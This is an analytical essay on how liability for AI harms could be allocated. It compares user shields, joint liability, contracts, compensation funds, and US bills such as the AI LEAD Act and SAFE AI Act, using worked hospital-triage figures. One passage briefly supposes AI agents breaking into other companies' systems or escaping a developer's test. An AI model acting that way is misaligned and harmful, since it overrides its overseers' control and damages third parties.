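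Pearson's opening case is awkward for his proposal. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, submitted cases to a court that ChatGPT had invented, after asking the chatbot whether they were real. He could have looked them up in a legal database in a few minutes, so he was probably the person who could most easily have prevented the harm. Pearson's shield might still protect Schwartz, because he said he never imagined that ChatGPT could fabricate cases.

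Pearson's proposal to shield non-expert users from liability has a loophole that companies could easily exploit. He suggests that a compulsory tutorial at sign-up would give users enough knowledge to count as experts. A chatbot company could then show everyone a ten-minute video and shift liability back to the people he wants to protect.

In the triage example, a liability shield that covered the clinician would also remove the hospital's vicarious liability for the clinician's 20 percent share. The patient could then recover that $200,000 only from the developer, and only if the developer were solvent.

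### Joint liability, contracts and funds

Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrow exception for generative AI, under which anyone who deploys or uses it without reasonable care would be jointly and severally liable. Their mock jurors sometimes moved the AI system's share of blame to the user, who may have no money. Suppose the jury in a $100,000 case assigns 25 percent of the blame to the victim, 30 percent to the company and 45 percent to a user with no money. The victim would collect $30,000 under several liability and $75,000 under the proposed rule.

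This remedy does not help when jurors shift blame to the victim, because the law deducts the victim's share of the fault from the damages before anyone pays. It also raises the same complaint as the Disney go-kart case, that a company can have to pay far more than its share.

Contracts can correct a bad division of incentives without a new law. When the developer in the worked case bears a 30 percent share, its customers bear the other $7 million, and the fix would save them $3.5 million. The developer needs only $500,000 more to make the fix worthwhile, so both sides gain if the customers pay it more than that but less than $3.5 million. One large hospital chain could make that bargain, but a thousand clinics would each save $3,500, and each would prefer to let the others pay. The injured patients have no part in the negotiation.

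A compensation fund is quicker for the victim because nobody has to identify the careless party. Since 1988 the American vaccine injury programme has paid people from a tax on each dose, usually without proof that a manufacturer was at fault. The victim must still show that the vaccine caused the injury, unless it is on the programme's list of injuries presumed to be caused by vaccines. Victims claiming from an AI fund would also have to show causation, and a similar list would be harder to write because AI tools do so many different things.

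A flat levy also does little to prevent accidents. If the developer in the worked case paid 10 percent of an industry-wide levy, the $2 million fix would reduce its levy bill by only $500,000. The fund could charge more to companies with worse records, or pay victims first and then sue whoever was careless. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which takes the second approach, a self-driving car's insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from the party responsible for the accident, such as the manufacturer.

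### The AI LEAD Act

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025. It would create a federal claim against a developer that:

- failed to take reasonable care in designing the system;
- failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings;
- broke an express promise about the product; or
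- supplied a defective product that was unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse.

Liability on the last ground is strict. The claimant must prove that the failure or defect was a proximate cause of the harm.

A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system, or if it intentionally misused the system and the misuse proximately caused the harm. A modification counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it, and it changed something fundamental, such as the system's purpose or function. The triage hospital's higher threshold would probably not qualify, either here or under the EU's directive.

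The court must then dismiss the deployer from the federal claim if the deployer asks, provided that the developer is in the case and can pay. The hospital's carelessness would matter only under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, however, the hospital may be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. The hospital could then seek repayment from the developer, but the developer would be unable to pay or hard to sue. The bill tries to make foreign companies easier to sue by requiring each to appoint an agent in the United States who can receive a lawsuit on its behalf.

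Like joint liability, this stand-in rule gives hospitals a reason to check a supplier's finances. But it could be much too harsh on ordinary users, because the bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, even for personal purposes. Under a literal reading, a person who uses a bankrupt company's chatbot could be liable for its defects.

If both parties contributed to the harm under the bill's tests, each "may be held jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" its conduct caused. This wording is confused because joint and several liability normally covers the whole loss, not a portion. A court could read the clause as making each party liable for the whole loss or for only a percentage, and the bill gives no method for setting the percentage.

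Under the AI LEAD Act, developers could not use contracts with deployers to waive rights or unreasonably limit their liability. The National Law Review raises the concern that the bill covers any suit filed after it becomes law, even if the harm happened earlier. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* tracker still listed the bill only as introduced. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

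### The SAFE AI Act and the rival bills

A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and the draft followed within about two weeks. Maloy is the bill's only Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.

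This allocation rule is meant for AI agents that break into other companies' systems. It fits when an agent escapes from the developer's own test, because nobody outside the company could have stopped it. It is harder to apply when a customer has given an agent excessive permissions. The developer did not intend the resulting damage, and the customer may have been able to prevent it more cheaply, so developers need some way to recover part of the cost from such customers.

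Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, another draft on harm by agents, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for users as well as makers of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

Other bills would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield them from lawsuits if they disclosed information about training and model specifications, according to VentureBeat (2025). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), filed in February, would shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This is nearly the reverse of Pearson's proposal. If the shield applied in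 the worked case, a developer that was careless but not reckless would pay nothing and would save $2 million by not fixing the fault. Disclosure might help injured people sue someone else, but the fault would remain in the tool.

In October 2024, the American Law Institute approved a project on civil liability for AI, led by the law professor Mark Geistfeld. It chose to write Principles, a set of recommendations for courts and legislatures, because there was too little case law to restate. The project will not give courts or companies binding percentages of responsibility, but courts sometimes adopt the Institute's recommendations, so its choice between negligence and strict liability could matter even if Congress passes no law.

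### Evidence on what divides the proposals

No single party has all the information about an AI system. Tesla had records of George McGee's inattention, for example, while only the triage hospital knows how its staff respond to alerts. This is a reason to hold developers responsible for general faults and deployers responsible for how they use the product, rather than blaming the same party for every accident.

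Supporters and critics of the user shield disagree about whether users can catch an AI system's mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only about 20 percent of the time and the most experienced about 45 percent. So checking an AI system's answer is hard, even for specialists. But looking up a court case is easier than reading a mammogram, so giving all users the same shield seems too crude.

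Negligence depends on courts detecting carelessness, and the evidence from medical malpractice is mixed. Studdert and colleagues (2006) reviewed closed American claims and found that 73 percent of patients injured by a medical error received compensation, which is above the two-thirds needed in the worked case. But these patients had all made a claim, and Localio and colleagues (1991) estimated that fewer than 2 percent of negligent injuries in New York hospitals led to a claim.

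Patients who never learn that a tool missed their illness will probably claim just as rarely. Rare claims also weaken strict liability, because even a developer responsible for the whole loss in the worked case would pay for the fix only if at least 40 percent of injured people claimed. Reporting and logging duties may therefore prevent more accidents than another change to the liability standard.

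The evidence on innovation supports some caution about increasing liability. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that moderate liability costs were associated with more research spending by American manufacturers, while very high costs were associated with less. Galasso and Luo (2022) found that after the jaw-implant litigation involving DuPont, suppliers of raw materials became wary of implant makers and patenting of new implants fell sharply. Pearson is inconsistent on this question, since he warns that strict liability would discourage AI development but expects developers to continue developing AI if they have to pay for their users' negligence.

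Open models are the clearest case where liability could stop useful work. Someone who gives a model away earns nothing from each use, cannot monitor how people use it, and cannot recall the copies. The AI LEAD Act, unlike the EU's directive, has no exemption for free software. A developer whose model someone else retrained would escape strict liability only if the retraining was the sole cause of the harm. An exemption would let volunteers continue their work but would leave some victims without a solvent defendant.

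### What each proposal does for dataset builders

Most of these proposals were designed with a developer and a customer in mind. They can affect dataset builders in ways nobody seems to have planned.

| Proposal | Likely effect on a dataset builder |
|---|---|
| Strict liability for developers | No direct strict liability, but the developer may try to recover from it |
| Negligence for every party | Liable for careless work, if somebody can trace the harm to the data |
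| Employer-style liability for deployers | The hospital pays first, and may then claim against it |
| Negligence shield for users | No protection, because the shield covers only end users |
| Joint liability for careless deployers and users | Outside the rule unless it also deploys or uses the system |
| Allocation by contract | Depends on its bargaining power |
| Compensation fund | Pays only if the levy covers data suppliers |

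The AI LEAD Act includes the selection of training data in a system's "design", so a developer could be liable for carelessly choosing bad records. A dataset builder that chose the records for a specific tool might count as one of its designers, and therefore as a developer. A firm that only labelled records chosen by someone else would have a better argument that it is not a developer.

Dataset builders can sometimes prevent harm at the lowest cost. Suppose that having a second person check every label costs $300,000 and prevents 20 injuries with total damages of $2 million. A dataset builder responsible for 10 percent of the damages would save only $200,000, so it would skip the check. A developer that bears the whole loss would pay $300,000 extra for checked labels, and could inspect a sample to confirm the work. This is a good reason to make the developer pay the patient while letting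 it recover from a builder that hid poor work. After the implant litigation, Congress took a similar approach in the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which protects raw material suppliers from most implant claims unless they failed to meet the agreed specifications.

### When fairness and deterrence disagree

The party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost is not necessarily the most blameworthy. A developer may be able to block a scam most cheaply, but the scammer still deserves the blame, and it would be unfair to excuse them merely because software is easier to change than people. The law can hold both liable and let the developer recover money from the scammer, even if the developer rarely collects much.

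If no other precaution is worth its cost, making the developer pay for the 50 injuries that the fix cannot prevent will not make the tool safer, although it may lead the developer to release fewer copies. One can still argue that a company that profits from a risky product should compensate the people the product injures. The usual reply is that the company will raise its prices, so other patients will pay. That seems acceptable when the patients who benefit from the tool each pay a little to compensate the few it harms, but less so when people who gained nothing from it must pay.

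Fairness also counts against some rules that seem efficient. A court could make an employer pay for a tired clinician's mistake to encourage better staffing, but that does not mean the clinician should face personal ruin for trusting a tool that most colleagues trusted. Fairness likewise counts against imposing a $1,000,000 judgment on a labeller who was paid a few cents per record, could never pay that sum, and had no say in how the records would be used.

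The AI LEAD Act would apply to past harm, where the goals of preventing harm and compensating victims conflict most sharply. New liability cannot prevent an accident that has already happened. The victim needs the money just as much as someone injured the day after the law passes, but the company priced and insured its product under the earlier rules. Congress could reasonably apply the new procedures to old claims, limit strict liability to products released after the law takes effect, and leave earlier victims their existing rights under state law.
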